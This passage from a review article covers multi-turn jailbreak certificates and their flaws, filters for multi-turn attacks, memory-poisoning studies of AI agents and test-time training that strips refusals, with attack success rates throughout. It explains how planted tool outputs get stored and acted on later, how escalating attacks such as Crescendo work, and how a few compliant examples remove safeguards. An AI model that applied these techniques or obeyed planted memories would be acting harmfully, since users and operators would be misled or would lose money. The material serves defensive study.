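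Taking the minimum of each side over all states and messages gives β ≤ p, and therefore β^k ≤ p^k. The appendix has the same problem, because its proof relies on the fact that an unsafe state always counts as a failure of persistence, which is why β cannot exceed p. One of the paper's illustrations uses β = 0.98 and p = 0.9, which no system can have.

The experiments nevertheless report a β of 0.79 and a p of 0.78 for Llama 2 7B. Both are estimates from samples, and with 100 samples a rate near 0.79 has a standard error of about four percentage points. But the estimation method should make β lower than p. It sets α so that about 95% of the safe samples keep enough margin, calculates the share of all samples that are safe and keep that margin, and lowers this share to the bottom of a confidence interval. An estimate of 0.79 therefore implies that at least 83% of those samples were safe, so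 the 0.78 must come from other samples or another procedure.

A different theorem might still use the margin. Because p covers all safe states, including those at the edge, a conversation that starts far from the edge could be safer than p implies for its first few turns. A bound that used this difference would need a separate safety probability for each distance from the edge, and would have to track the margin as it shrinks. With α = 0.2, persistence guarantees only 0.8^10, or 11%, of the original margin after ten turns.

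### Results for six models

Liu and colleagues tested six models, all now more than a year old, with edits of up to five characters. They compared the bounds with how often each model stayed safe in 100 trials of two attacks. These are the results for ten turns:

| Model | Simple bound, p^10 | MTCR bound | Safe under random edits | Safe under Crescendo-style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.32 | 73% | 62% |
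| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.28 | 70% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.22 | 60% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.11 | 0.18 | 56% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 0.13 | 49% | 38% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 40% | 30% |

The MTCR figures come from a formula that combines modes with persistence. For a route with τ changes of mode, it simplifies to

combined bound = mode bound × β^τ.

Since β is at most 1, the combined bound can't be higher than the mode bound. But for Llama 2 over five turns, the paper reports 0.34 with modes alone and 0.36 with the combined formula, and the combined figure is also higher at ten, fifteen and twenty turns.

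The printed algorithm doesn't produce these figures either. It gives every mode except the starting one an initial value of 0 and then repeatedly takes the minimum, so with four separate modes the combined bound is always 0. Initializing the unreachable modes to infinity would fix this, but the reported results would still be inconsistent with the formula.

Liu and colleagues are somewhat reassured that observed safety was always higher than the bound. This is a weak test, because any low enough bound would pass, and neither attack looked for the target's weak points. One made random edits to harmful requests. The other sent fixed escalating templates, also with random edits, so unlike Crescendo it couldn't react to the replies. The observed rates are also less precise than the paper reports. Its 95% intervals are at most ±5 points, but 62 safe trials out of 100 are consistent with a true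 rate anywhere from about 52% to 72%.

The results also depend on how safety is judged. Most use a detector that looks for refusal phrases and a list of unsafe keywords. With a trained classifier instead, Llama 2's five-turn bound fell from 0.36 to 0.33, while its observed safety under the Crescendo-style attack rose from 55% to 59%.

### Can 100 samples find a minimum?

Without persistence and the combined formula, the simple bound remains. It is mathematically sound if p is known, but the experiments don't establish p.

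For each mode, Liu and colleagues made 100 randomly edited prompts and recorded the share of safe replies. This share is an average over random edits, but the theorem requires a minimum over every safe state and every permitted edit. A 50-character message has about 1.6 × 10^16 variants with exactly five characters replaced, if each replacement can be any of the other 94 printable keyboard characters. If one in a million of these variants always got a harmful reply, p would be 0, but 100 random samples would include none of them 99.99% of the time. Like C3LLM's intervals, the result covers only one distribution, in this case random typing errors.

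*Randomised smoothing* can turn averages into worst-case guarantees, but those guarantees apply to a modified system. SmoothLLM, a defence for single prompts, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, sends them all to the target and uses the majority outcome. Its guarantee also assumes that the text the attacker adds to the request is "k-unstable", which means that the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of that text change (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025). *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with a weaker, probabilistic assumption.

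This assumption is plausible for optimiser-tuned strings of odd characters, but much less so for an ordinary question, which usually keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors. Liu and colleagues also call their method randomised smoothing, but they describe counting safe replies from the ordinary target, without the vote that the argument needs.

Another uncertainty is whether the modes cover every safe state, as the theorem requires. The researchers built the modes by clustering 500 ordinary, safe conversations and set each boundary at the 90th percentile of distance from the cluster's centre, so about a tenth of those conversations lie outside their own cluster's boundary. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker may well steer towards states unlike any of the 500.

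### Five characters and no change of meaning

Even a perfect version of the certificate would cover only small edits. The limit is five characters, enough for a few typing errors. One of the paper's examples of a permitted edit deletes an eight-letter word, which exceeds that limit. The bound is also sensitive to the limit, falling from 0.49 with three edits to 0.24 with seven for Llama 2 over five turns.

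Crescendo's messages are far outside this range. A tester could use an escalating script as the reference, but the certificate would then cover only that script and close misspellings of it. Liu and colleagues point out that their framework would also work for larger changes of meaning if there were a single-turn certificate for them. That certificate would be hard to produce, since it would have to cover everything an attacker might say on a subject.

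### Why a frozen model may have no general bound

If the attacker can write anything, there may be no useful bound to find. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove this for frozen models under certain assumptions. They treat the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

P = w × P_bad + (1 − w) × P_good.

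Training can make w tiny but, by assumption, not zero. (The paper uses α for w and β for the quantity called d below. They are unrelated to the α and β in MTCR.) The theorem has two main conditions:

- P_bad goes on behaving badly, on average, after every possible prompt.
- Text drawn from P_bad remains distinguishable from P_good. On average, each new sentence raises the logarithm of the ratio P_bad / P_good by at least d.

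A prompt s then works like evidence in Bayes' rule:

odds of the bad part after s = [w / (1 − w)] × [P_bad(s) / P_good(s)].

Each sentence typical of P_bad multiplies these odds by roughly e^d, so a long enough run of them outweighs any positive w. A prompt that brings the model's average behaviour score within δ of the bad part's level needs at most

[log(1/w) + log(1/δ) + log 4] / d sentences.

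With w at one in a billion, δ = 0.1 and d = 5, that is about five sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds less than a sentence and a half. Choosing the best of n replies adds log(n)/d sentences, which grows slowly with n.

In a conversation, the target's replies also count as evidence, and at first they mostly favour the good part, so the attacker has to add text to outweigh them. Wolf and colleagues estimate a ratio from measurements on Llama 2 13B that implies about one and a half sentences of attack for every sentence of reply, leaving aside smaller terms. In this theoretical model, an attacker who can delete refusals does not need that extra text, which gives a formal reason why backtracking is so useful.

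Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism by training a copy of Llama 2 13B to show the negative side of one trait, agreeableness, as a stand-in for P_bad. When they fed the copy's text to the ordinary chat model, the chat model's behaviour shifted after a few sentences, close to the three their fitted curve predicted. The result supports the mechanism but does not show that it applies to every harmful behaviour, because the copy is not a true component of the chat model and the trait is mild compared with the goals of most jailbreaks.

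The abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability "within the limits of this framework", and those limits exclude some models. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence one time in a hundred, bad behaviour has a positive probability, but no prompt can make it more common. The theorem doesn't apply because no part of this model keeps behaving badly from one sentence to the next. It also doesn't apply if the bad part can stop behaving badly partway through, or if the model learns to treat a long run of harmful text as a reason to refuse.

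The result therefore follows mostly from the assumption that the prompt is evidence for a bad part that never recovers; given that, the conclusion is close to ordinary Bayesian updating. The assumption isn't absurd, since real models do pick up personas from context, but nobody has shown that it holds exactly for a deployed model.

Three other impossibility results also depend on strong conditions:

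- *Mission Impossible* (2024) assumes that safety training leaves in place the harmful content a model learned earlier.
- *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that one fixed set of weights can't exactly match two different targets, one on harmful inputs and one on harmless ones. The proof relies on functions so smooth that their values on a small region determine them across the whole connected space. It rules out an exact match, but a close approximation might be good enough.
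- *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers, programs that process a prompt before the model sees it. No wrapper can remove every failure if it is continuous and leaves useful prompts usable. A filter that blocks one message and passes a very similar one makes a jump, so it doesn't meet the continuity condition.

These results don't contradict MTCR's aim, since they don't limit the attacker to five edits.

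### Keeping a dialogue inside a safe region

Wolf and colleagues conclude that developers need methods that control a model while it is in use. One candidate comes from control engineering, where a *barrier function* defines a set of states that a machine must not leave. If every permitted action from inside the set keeps the machine there, it never leaves, and the set is called *invariant*. In MTCR's terms, p would be 1, so p^k would also be 1 however long the conversation lasts.

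Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, apply this idea to chat. Their filter works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each message and reply into a list of numbers.
2. A small neural network updates a hidden state x after every turn, so that the state carries information about the conversation so far.
3. A second network reads the state and the next message u, and computes h(x, u), the predicted probability of an unsafe reply minus the probability of the most likely safe rating.
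4. If h(x, u) + η is zero or more, the filter blocks the message before it reaches the target. A larger η makes the filter stricter.

The barrier function takes the worst case over every message that could reasonably come next:

φ(x) = max over u of h(x, u) + η.

A negative φ means that, according to the predictor, no next message can produce a harmful reply. The theorem guarantees invariant safety if φ is negative now and would still be negative after any possible message.

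The maximum is hard to compute because nobody can list every reasonable message. Hu and colleagues assume that the messages in known attacks are the worst ones available, so training only has to check those. The assumption fails if an attacker has a more effective message. The theorem also applies only to the networks' model of the dialogue, and does not bound how often that model mispredicts the real target. If the predictor misses a harmful message, the conversation can leave the safe region while φ is still negative.

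The researchers trained the filter on three attacks against GPT-3.5 and then used it with other models. It reduced success by varying amounts:

| Target | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% |
| o1 | 51.0% → 9.0% | 44.5% → 28.0% | 53.0% → 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → 4.0% | 21.5% → 12.0% | 9.5% → 4.5% |

These reductions are useful, especially because the filter also worked on models it had not seen in training. But true invariance would make every number after the arrow zero, and all three attacks were in the training data.

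A stricter filter also blocks more harmless questions. On Llama 3 8B, raising η from 0 to 0.001 cut Crescendo's success rate from 36% to 18%, but it also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 64.5% to 46.7%. Such a small change in η could have this effect only if many harmless questions lie almost exactly on the boundary. Hu and colleagues explain that the filter blocks unfamiliar knowledge questions asked without any context.

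A separate test found larger gaps. In *TRACE*, a defence unrelated to the attack-training method of the same name, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran seven multi-turn attacks against Llama 3.1 8B with 120 harmful goals. The barrier filter lowered the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%. It cut ICON's success rate from 86.7% to 7.5%, but X-Teaming's only from 90.8% to 85.8% and Crescendo's from 74.2% to 60.0%. Miah and colleagues were comparing the filter with their own defence, so they had less reason to tune it. Still, we would expect results this uneven if known attacks don't supply the worst messages.

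Miah and colleagues prove no theorem about their own defence. Before each reply, a specially trained model lists signs of manipulation in the conversation, weighs an innocent reading of the user's intent against a hostile one, and decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or refuse. With this defence, the average attack success rate was 14.5%, and the model still complied fully with 93.3% of harmless but sensitive requests. They warn that an attacker who knew the list of signs could write messages to avoid them, which none of the seven attacks was designed to do.

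## MemoryDojo: histories that act through stored memory

The attacks described so far take place within one session, so clearing the context ends their effect. But if an attacker gets a false or malicious note into an assistant's stored memory, the harm can come weeks later, in a session the attacker takes no part in. Security researchers call this *memory poisoning*. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) traces how a single planted text affects an agent's later work under five memory systems.

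### How memory changes the search

After session t, the system updates its store M:

M_t = U(M_(t−1), session t)

U stands for whatever the system does at this point, such as copying text, summarising it, extracting facts or merging them with old ones. When the next request x_(t+1) arrives, the system searches the store and places the result c_(t+1) in front of the request:

c_(t+1) = ρ(M_t, x_(t+1))

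An earlier session can influence the model only through what U kept and ρ picked out, or through changes the agent made elsewhere, such as a file it saved. The cause and the harm may be many sessions apart, so a transcript of the harmful session alone may not show where the instruction came from.

The attacker must now also choose which sessions to plant text in. In a run of 60 sessions, a single text can go in any of the first 59. An attacker with three different fragments can place them in three different sessions in 59 × 58 × 57 = 195,054 ways, not counting choices of wording. Testing one arrangement can require running all 60 sessions.

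### One insertion, then ordinary work

MemoryDojo combines tasks from AgentDojo, an older test of agents that use tools, into 155 trajectories. The tasks cover four domains: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each task is one session. Of the trajectories, 93 stay in one domain and last 3 to 35 sessions, and 31 mix all four domains and last up to 60. The remaining 31 first fill the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations, then repeat the mixed tasks.

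The attacker acts only once, in a chosen session t_0, by appending text to one *observation*, a result that a tool returns to the agent, such as an email or a document. The attacker does not alter the user's requests or any later tool results. Each domain has a fixed attacker objective, such as getting the agent to send a particular email, transfer $10 or recommend a particular hotel. A run counts as a success if the agent carries out the objective in at least one session after t_0. Actions during t_0 don't count, because the agent could be reacting to the text itself rather than to a memory of it.

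The five memory systems store different things. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti keeps a graph of facts and relations, and Mem0 keeps a list of facts that a language model extracts. Memora links its facts to records of the original sessions. Letta has a searchable archive and a core block, which it shows the agent in every session. All the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and the single-domain ones also used three other models.

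Yang and colleagues optimised the wording of the planted text but did not search over histories. A second model revised the text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and results from separate practice tasks. The researchers fixed the insertion point in advance, at the first session in most experiments and at the midpoint in one. MemoryDojo's rates are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve by also choosing the session or spreading the text over several sessions.

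These are the single-domain results for GPT-5.6 Luna with the optimised text:

| Memory system | Text written to memory | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
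| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti stored the text every time but affected the fewest tasks. It keeps the full record of a session, but its search returns only short facts about relations. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the retrieved facts omitted the text even though the store held it word for word. The effect also depends on the agent's model. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Letta supplied the text in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them.

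Optimising the text increased the share of later tasks affected by 1.6 percentage points for Graphiti and 31 points for Letta. For Mem0, it raised that share from 7.9% to 21.0%, but lowered the share of runs in which the agent carried out the objective during the insertion session from 21.0% to 9.7%. A tester who stopped after that session would have wrongly judged the original text to be more dangerous.

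### What came before the insertion

The results also depend heavily on the rest of the history. This table gives the share of later tasks affected under four conditions:

| Memory system | One domain, first session | One domain, midpoint | Mixed domains | Mixed domains, after 48 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 31.9% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 6.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
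| Mem0 | 21.0% | 25.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 23.4% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

Most of the drop in mixed domains comes from tasks unrelated to the objective. The agent carried out the objective in 11–38% of cases when the task was in the same domain, compared with 0–6% when it was not.

Letta went from the most affected system to the least when its memory already held 48 conversations. A text that reached its core block early stayed in view, and the agent still acted on it in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the insertion. With the 48 conversations already stored, Letta retrieved the text in only 8% of later tasks, and the agent did not act on it in any of 124 runs. If those runs were independent, this result would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.9% of runs, but they are not fully independent because each of 31 trajectories appears four times with different objectives.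 Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to the core block.

An evaluation that starts from an empty memory can therefore rank memory systems differently from one that starts from a memory in normal use. The second kind is more realistic for a product that people have used for months.

### Why three rates are better than one

For a memory attack to cause harm in a later session, three things have to happen in order:

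Pr[harm] = Pr[written] × Pr[retrieved, if written] × Pr[acted on, if retrieved]

Suppose a system writes a planted text to memory 80% of the time, retrieves it for half of later tasks, and acts on it in half of those tasks. The chance of harm in a later task is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Another system writes the text only 25% of the time but always retrieves it, and acts on it 80% of the time. Its chance of harm is also 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2.

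The two systems need different repairs. If an attacker could always get the text written, the rate would rise from 0.2 to only 0.25 in the first system, but to 0.8 in the second. Nearly all of the second system's protection therefore comes from refusing to write the text.

The harm also falls differently. Over ten later tasks, if retrieval and action vary independently from task to task, the first system causes harm at least once in

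0.8 × (1 − 0.75^10) ≈ 75%

of runs, and the second in about 25%, though in those runs it misbehaves on most tasks. MemoryDojo contains real cases of both patterns. After the 48 conversations, Memora affected only 5.3% of later tasks but 45% of runs. Letta with the original text affected 15.3% of tasks and 16.7% of runs, which suggests that it acted on the text in most later tasks or in none.

### Sleeper memories

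Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the three rates separately on six models. In their attack, the user asks an assistant about a document that the attacker has altered, and the assistant stores a false fact about the user. That memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. The researchers used an automated search to find a wording that worked across many documents, then tested it on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. Of the false memories, 500 aimed to change what the assistant says, for instance by inventing a brand preference, and 200 aimed to change what an agent does.

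These results are for agent actions when the assistant controlled its own memory. The researchers placed the false memory in the store themselves before measuring retrieval, and in the context before measuring action, to keep these later stages comparable between models. A related task is one on the same topic as the false memory.

| Model | Written | Retrieved for a related task | Acted on in a related task | Acted on in an unrelated task |
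|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 11% |

Retrieved memories caused the intended action in 45.5% of evaluations across related and unrelated tasks combined. The abstract's figure of 60–89% covers related tasks only.

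Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks safe overall because it rarely wrote the false memory and often told the user about the attempt. But once a false memory was in its context, it acted on that memory in 60% of related tasks. It also stored 64% of the false memories aimed at conversation, so its refusal to write depended on the kind of memory. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern in conversation. It wrote 99.4% of the false memories, but they influenced only 42% of related conversations.

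The write rate depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. GPT-5.5 wrote fewer false memories when it was given a different provider's memory tools and document format. Using a separate program to manage the memory also usually lowered the rate. That program received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the false fact had to appear in the reply before it could be stored. The average write rate ranged from 24% to 64% depending on which model the program used.

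Measuring the rates separately does not replace testing the whole chain. GPT-5.4's three rates for related agent tasks multiply to about 79%, but the highest end-to-end rate that Pulipaka and colleagues report for any model on those tasks is 66%.

The defences they tried mostly act on the first rate. Instructing the model not to form memories from outside content hardly helped GPT-5.4, which still wrote 96.8% of the conversational memories. An automatically refined version of the instruction cut the rate to between 0% and 6.2% on all six models. When the researchers let the attack adapt to this defence, the rate for Kimi K2.6 rose from 6.2% to 64.6%, while Claude and Gemini stayed at zero. Testing a defence only against the original attack could therefore understate the rate by a factor of about ten.

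### Records that look harmless when written

A filter that checks each memory before storing it relies on harmful memories looking harmful on their own. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested this assumption with 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. In the first, a single record is plainly false or malicious. In the second, the attacker spreads the content over several records that are each plausible and do harm only when the agent reads them together. In the third, a record does nothing until a particular situation comes up, such as preparing a monthly report.

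Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, gave the attacker's intended answer in 62.6% of cases on average when they had no defence. The table breaks this down by level for three of the defences:

| Defence | Single record | Several records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
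| Writing, retrieval and anomaly defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Checking before writing removed most of the single-record attacks but left far more of the others. Preferring reliable sources did little except against attacks that needed several records, where losing one fragment can break the attack. Combining the two defences worked best at every level and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 94.4% to 93.8%. However, these attacks were fixed, and the results for Kimi K2.6 show how much an adaptive attacker can recover.

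Gao and colleagues also removed memories from the retrieved set and ran the same request again. Let Δ_i be the change in the answer when record i is missing, and Δ_ij the change when both i and j are. Their measure of interaction is

Ω_ij = Δ_i + Δ_j − Δ_ij.

A change from a poisoned answer to a clean one scores 1, and no change scores 0. If an attack needs both records, removing either one stops it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the records are copies and either is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A test that deletes records one at a time would wrongly count both copies as harmless, the same weakness as in He and colleagues' deletion test for conversation turns.

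In MemPoison, removing every attack record made 89–96% of the poisoned answers clean, depending on the level. This is good evidence that the stored records caused the behaviour and that removing them repairs it, if someone knows which ones to remove.

### Useful memory and exposed memory

A system could avoid all of this by storing very little, but it would be less useful for long projects. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, using the same model in both. HERMES saves information more readily and less selectively than OpenClaw, and it condenses its history into memory sooner. It also loads its stored memory automatically at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search.

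Averaged over the types of attack, OpenClaw wrote the planted content to memory 34.3% of the time and HERMES 66.7%. Once written, the content influenced a later session 17.4% of the time in OpenClaw and 64.7% in HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each of the five types of attack that apply to both programs, and then averaging, gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for HERMES. HERMES's combined rate is about eight times OpenClaw's, though it wrote the content only about twice as often, because the written content was also more likely to influence its later sessions.

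Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison. Their experiments measured only how easily the agents were poisoned, not how well they handled long tasks. They also used a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the two programs they compared, OpenClaw and HERMES, differ in many ways. MemoryDojo offers some evidence on usefulness. The systems that best answered questions about the 48 conversations afterwards, A-MEM (77% correct) and Memora (75%), also retrieved the planted text most often, in 38% and 44% of later tasks. But Graphiti answered 70% correctly and retrieved the text in only 5% of tasks. With 31 underlying conversation histories, the gap between 70% and 77% is small, so useful memory may not require nearly as much exposure as the comparison of OpenClaw and HERMES suggests.

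Existing filters for malicious instructions do not remove the trade-off. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Retraining three of the filters on memory attacks improved two slightly but did not improve the best one.

### What PerMIT proves

Another approach is to let the agent store anything but control how stored content can influence its decisions. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *PerMIT*, a memory system based on this principle, and proved two theorems about it. PerMIT trusts only what the user types and what someone has confirmed. Everything else, including every tool result, enters the store as untrusted.

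The agent's main model never reads untrusted memories directly. A second model, which has no tools, searches them and returns a *handle*, a label that points to a piece of text without revealing it. Before the main model can read the text or pass it to a tool, a person or another model must approve it at a confirmation gate, which shows the exact text and its source.

The first theorem, *Action Integrity*, concerns sensitive tools, such as one that sends money. Every value that reaches such a tool is either something the user typed, character for character, or something the user has approved in exactly that form for exactly that tool. The second, *Reasoning Integrity*, compares two runs with the same user input, the same trusted memory, the same random choices and the same schedule, but any difference at all in their untrusted memories:

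if display record 1 = display record 2, then behaviour 1 = behaviour 2.

The display record contains everything shown at the gate and every decision made there. Hidden memories can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays.

Jiang and colleagues checked both theorems in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The theorems hold for any attacker and for runs of any length, whereas MTCR's bounds for models without memory shrink with every turn. They rest on these assumptions:

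- The system labels every piece of content with its true source.
- Stored content never changes after it is written.
- The gate displays exactly what it will release.
- For Action Integrity, an approval means that the user really intends that value for that tool.

The Lean proofs cover the core of the system for a single user. The extension that lets many users share approved memories has only conventional written proofs, and its guarantees are probabilistic. The Lean proofs are also about a mathematical model of PerMIT, so an error in PerMIT's software could still break the guarantee.

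Even a perfect implementation of PerMIT would not guarantee safe behaviour, because "trusted" describes where content came from and who approved it. A user can approve a false claim. A model that acts as the verifier can accept a harmful claim, which violates the last assumption. An attacker can also try to make the displayed content persuasive, and Reasoning Integrity does not cover runs whose displays differ.

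Separate approvals can also combine to permit a payment the user never approved. Suppose a user approves a payment of $50 to a shop and later one of $5,000 to a builder. The payment tool now has approval for both amounts and both recipients, so the theorem would permit a payment of $5,000 to the shop. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an approval covers a value and a tool, but not the task, the time or the other values in the call. Neither theorem restricts a user who deliberately seeks harmful help. All of Crescendo's messages would count as trusted, because the user typed them.

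In tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of dormant memory attacks, no attack succeeded against PerMIT with any of three model verifiers. When the gate accepted every request, 0–10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the main model. The test is therefore better evidence about the separation between the two models than about the verifiers' judgement. Jiang and colleagues leave open how the verifiers would perform against an attacker who keeps rewriting the content until they accept it.

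### Listing, comparing and undoing memories

Unlike changed weights, a memory store has separate entries, so a tester with access can list them, compare copies from before and after a session, delete an entry or restore an earlier copy. In the assistants that Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed, Claude's memory tool can view, add, remove and replace entries, while the tool they used for Gemini can only save new ones.

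Restoring a copy lets a tester backtrack across sessions, much as Crescendo backtracks across turns. Suppose a tester wants to try one text at each of the 59 possible sessions in a 60-session run. Starting from scratch each time takes 59 × 60 = 3,540 sessions. If the tester first runs the history once without an attack and saves the state after every session, each trial can start at the insertion point, and the total falls to

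60 + (60 + 59 + … + 2) = 1,889.

A tester who tries many texts late in the history saves much more. Restoring the same copy before each trial also keeps the trials from affecting one another, which statistical bounds such as C3LLM's require.

Yang and colleagues compare copies to trace where a planted text went. They separate *persistence*, in which the system retrieves an entry from the original insertion, from *propagation*, in which later sessions have created new entries with the same content. An agent can produce such a copy by obeying the text and then recording what it did. Of the later tasks in which A-MEM retrieved the optimised text, 63% involved at least one copy and 13% involved only copies. Deleting the original entry just before these tasks would still have left the text in the agent's context in every task that retrieved a copy.

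Restoring a copy of the store from before the insertion removes the original and its descendants, but it also removes everything useful the system has learned since. The tester also has to know when the insertion happened, and a plausible fact or a fragment of a larger attack may not stand out in a list.

MemoryDojo also carries calendars, files and account balances forward from one session to the next, so a tester has to restore those as well as the memory store to repeat a run exactly. In a real deployment, restoring the memory does not recall a sent email or reverse a payment. If the altered document is still in the user's folder, the agent may read it again and write the same memory back.

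## Test-time training: histories that change the weights

A model that uses *test-time training* (TTT) treats the text it is processing as training data and adjusts some of its own weights while in use. These are its *fast weights*; its slow weights stay fixed after training. What the model learns is spread across many fast weights and mixed with everything else it has learned this way, so a tester can't list or delete separate entries as they could in a memory store.

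### How a model trains on what it reads

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, start from a simple version of the update:

1. The model predicts the next token of the text it is reading.
2. It computes a loss ℓ_t, which is high if it gave the actual token a low probability.
3. It moves the fast weights W a little in the direction that would have lowered the loss:

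W_t = W_(t−1) − η ∇ℓ_t(W_(t−1))

4. It reads on with the new weights.

The gradient ∇ℓ_t is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

The purpose is to process long texts with less computation. An ordinary model attends to all the preceding text for each new token, so every token takes more computation than the last. The model that Tandon and colleagues built attends directly only to a window of recent text, and its fast weights must store the gist of the rest. With a context of 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a standard model. It updates only certain layers in the last quarter of the network, and each of these is paired with a fixed layer meant to keep the model from forgetting what it learned in training. The experiments measured prediction and speed, so they don't show whether these fixed layers would also preserve refusals.

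The full version updates the model's weights once per batch of tokens, including when the model's own output fills a batch. If an attacker elicited a long harmful reply, the model could then train on that reply.

In another design, the same document changes the weights differently depending on what the user asks. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that training equally on every part of a long chat history barely helped a model answer questions about it (33.6% correct, against 33.4% without training). Making the update stronger for passages relevant to the user's question improved the answers.

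How long a weight change lasts matters a lot for safety. Some systems discard it after one request, so the next user gets the original model. Others keep it until the session ends. A few carry it forward indefinitely, so the order of earlier sessions can affect all later ones.

### Updates that last for one request

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested updates of the first kind on seven open models with 50 harmful goals from AdvBench. The weights went back to their original values after each request. The paper has three threat models, which differ in what the model trains on before it answers:

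- *Self-supervised.* The model trains on the user's request and nothing else.
- *Few-shot.* The attacker supplies a few other harmful requests, each with the opening words of a compliant answer.
- *Generation-phase.* The attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant answer to the request itself.

The table gives ASR@10 (at least one harmful reply in ten). Each figure is the highest across the amounts of training the researchers tried. They updated all the weights in the first three models, and for the others they trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones.

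| Model | No updates | Self-supervised | Few-shot | Generation-phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 18% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 18% | 96% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 24% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 8% | 94% | 92% |

With adapters, the averages over all seven models were 4% without updates, 17% with self-supervised updates, 95% with few-shot updates and 93% with generation-phase updates. The self-supervised result supports a quite different claim from the few-shot and generation-phase results.

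The 17% figure is for a service that trains on each request automatically. The attacker only has to make the request, and the update alone makes some models more likely to comply. The paper describes this as adaptation without any harmful data, which is true of the extra data, but the request itself is harmful. The effect also varied with the model and the amount of training. Qwen3 8B rose to 16% with the least training and fell back to 2% with more. The two largest models hardly changed, and Llama 3 70B's rise from 4% to 8% is a difference of two goals out of 50, which could easily be chance. But Antonelli and colleagues reused settings from smaller models for these two, so better-chosen settings might have had more effect.

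In the other two threat models, the attacker chooses what the model learns and trains it to begin by agreeing. This is a small fine-tuning attack. Earlier work had already shown that fine-tuning can remove refusals, and the new finding is how little training it takes. The results show that a provider who lets users supply the adaptation data gives them a way to remove the safeguards, but not that training on ordinary conversations would make a model lose its refusals.

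No company offered TTT as a service, so the researchers used a commercial fine-tuning service as a stand-in. On that service, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B reached 100% with few-shot updates and 98% with generation-phase updates. Self-supervised updates, by contrast, had no effect on either of the two models tested, which is another reason to treat the claims separately.

### When the output is broken rather than harmful

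Training on a single short text can damage a model. It may then repeat the opening it has learned, echo the request or produce gibberish. Such replies often start with an agreeable phrase, and an automated judge can misclassify them as successful attacks.

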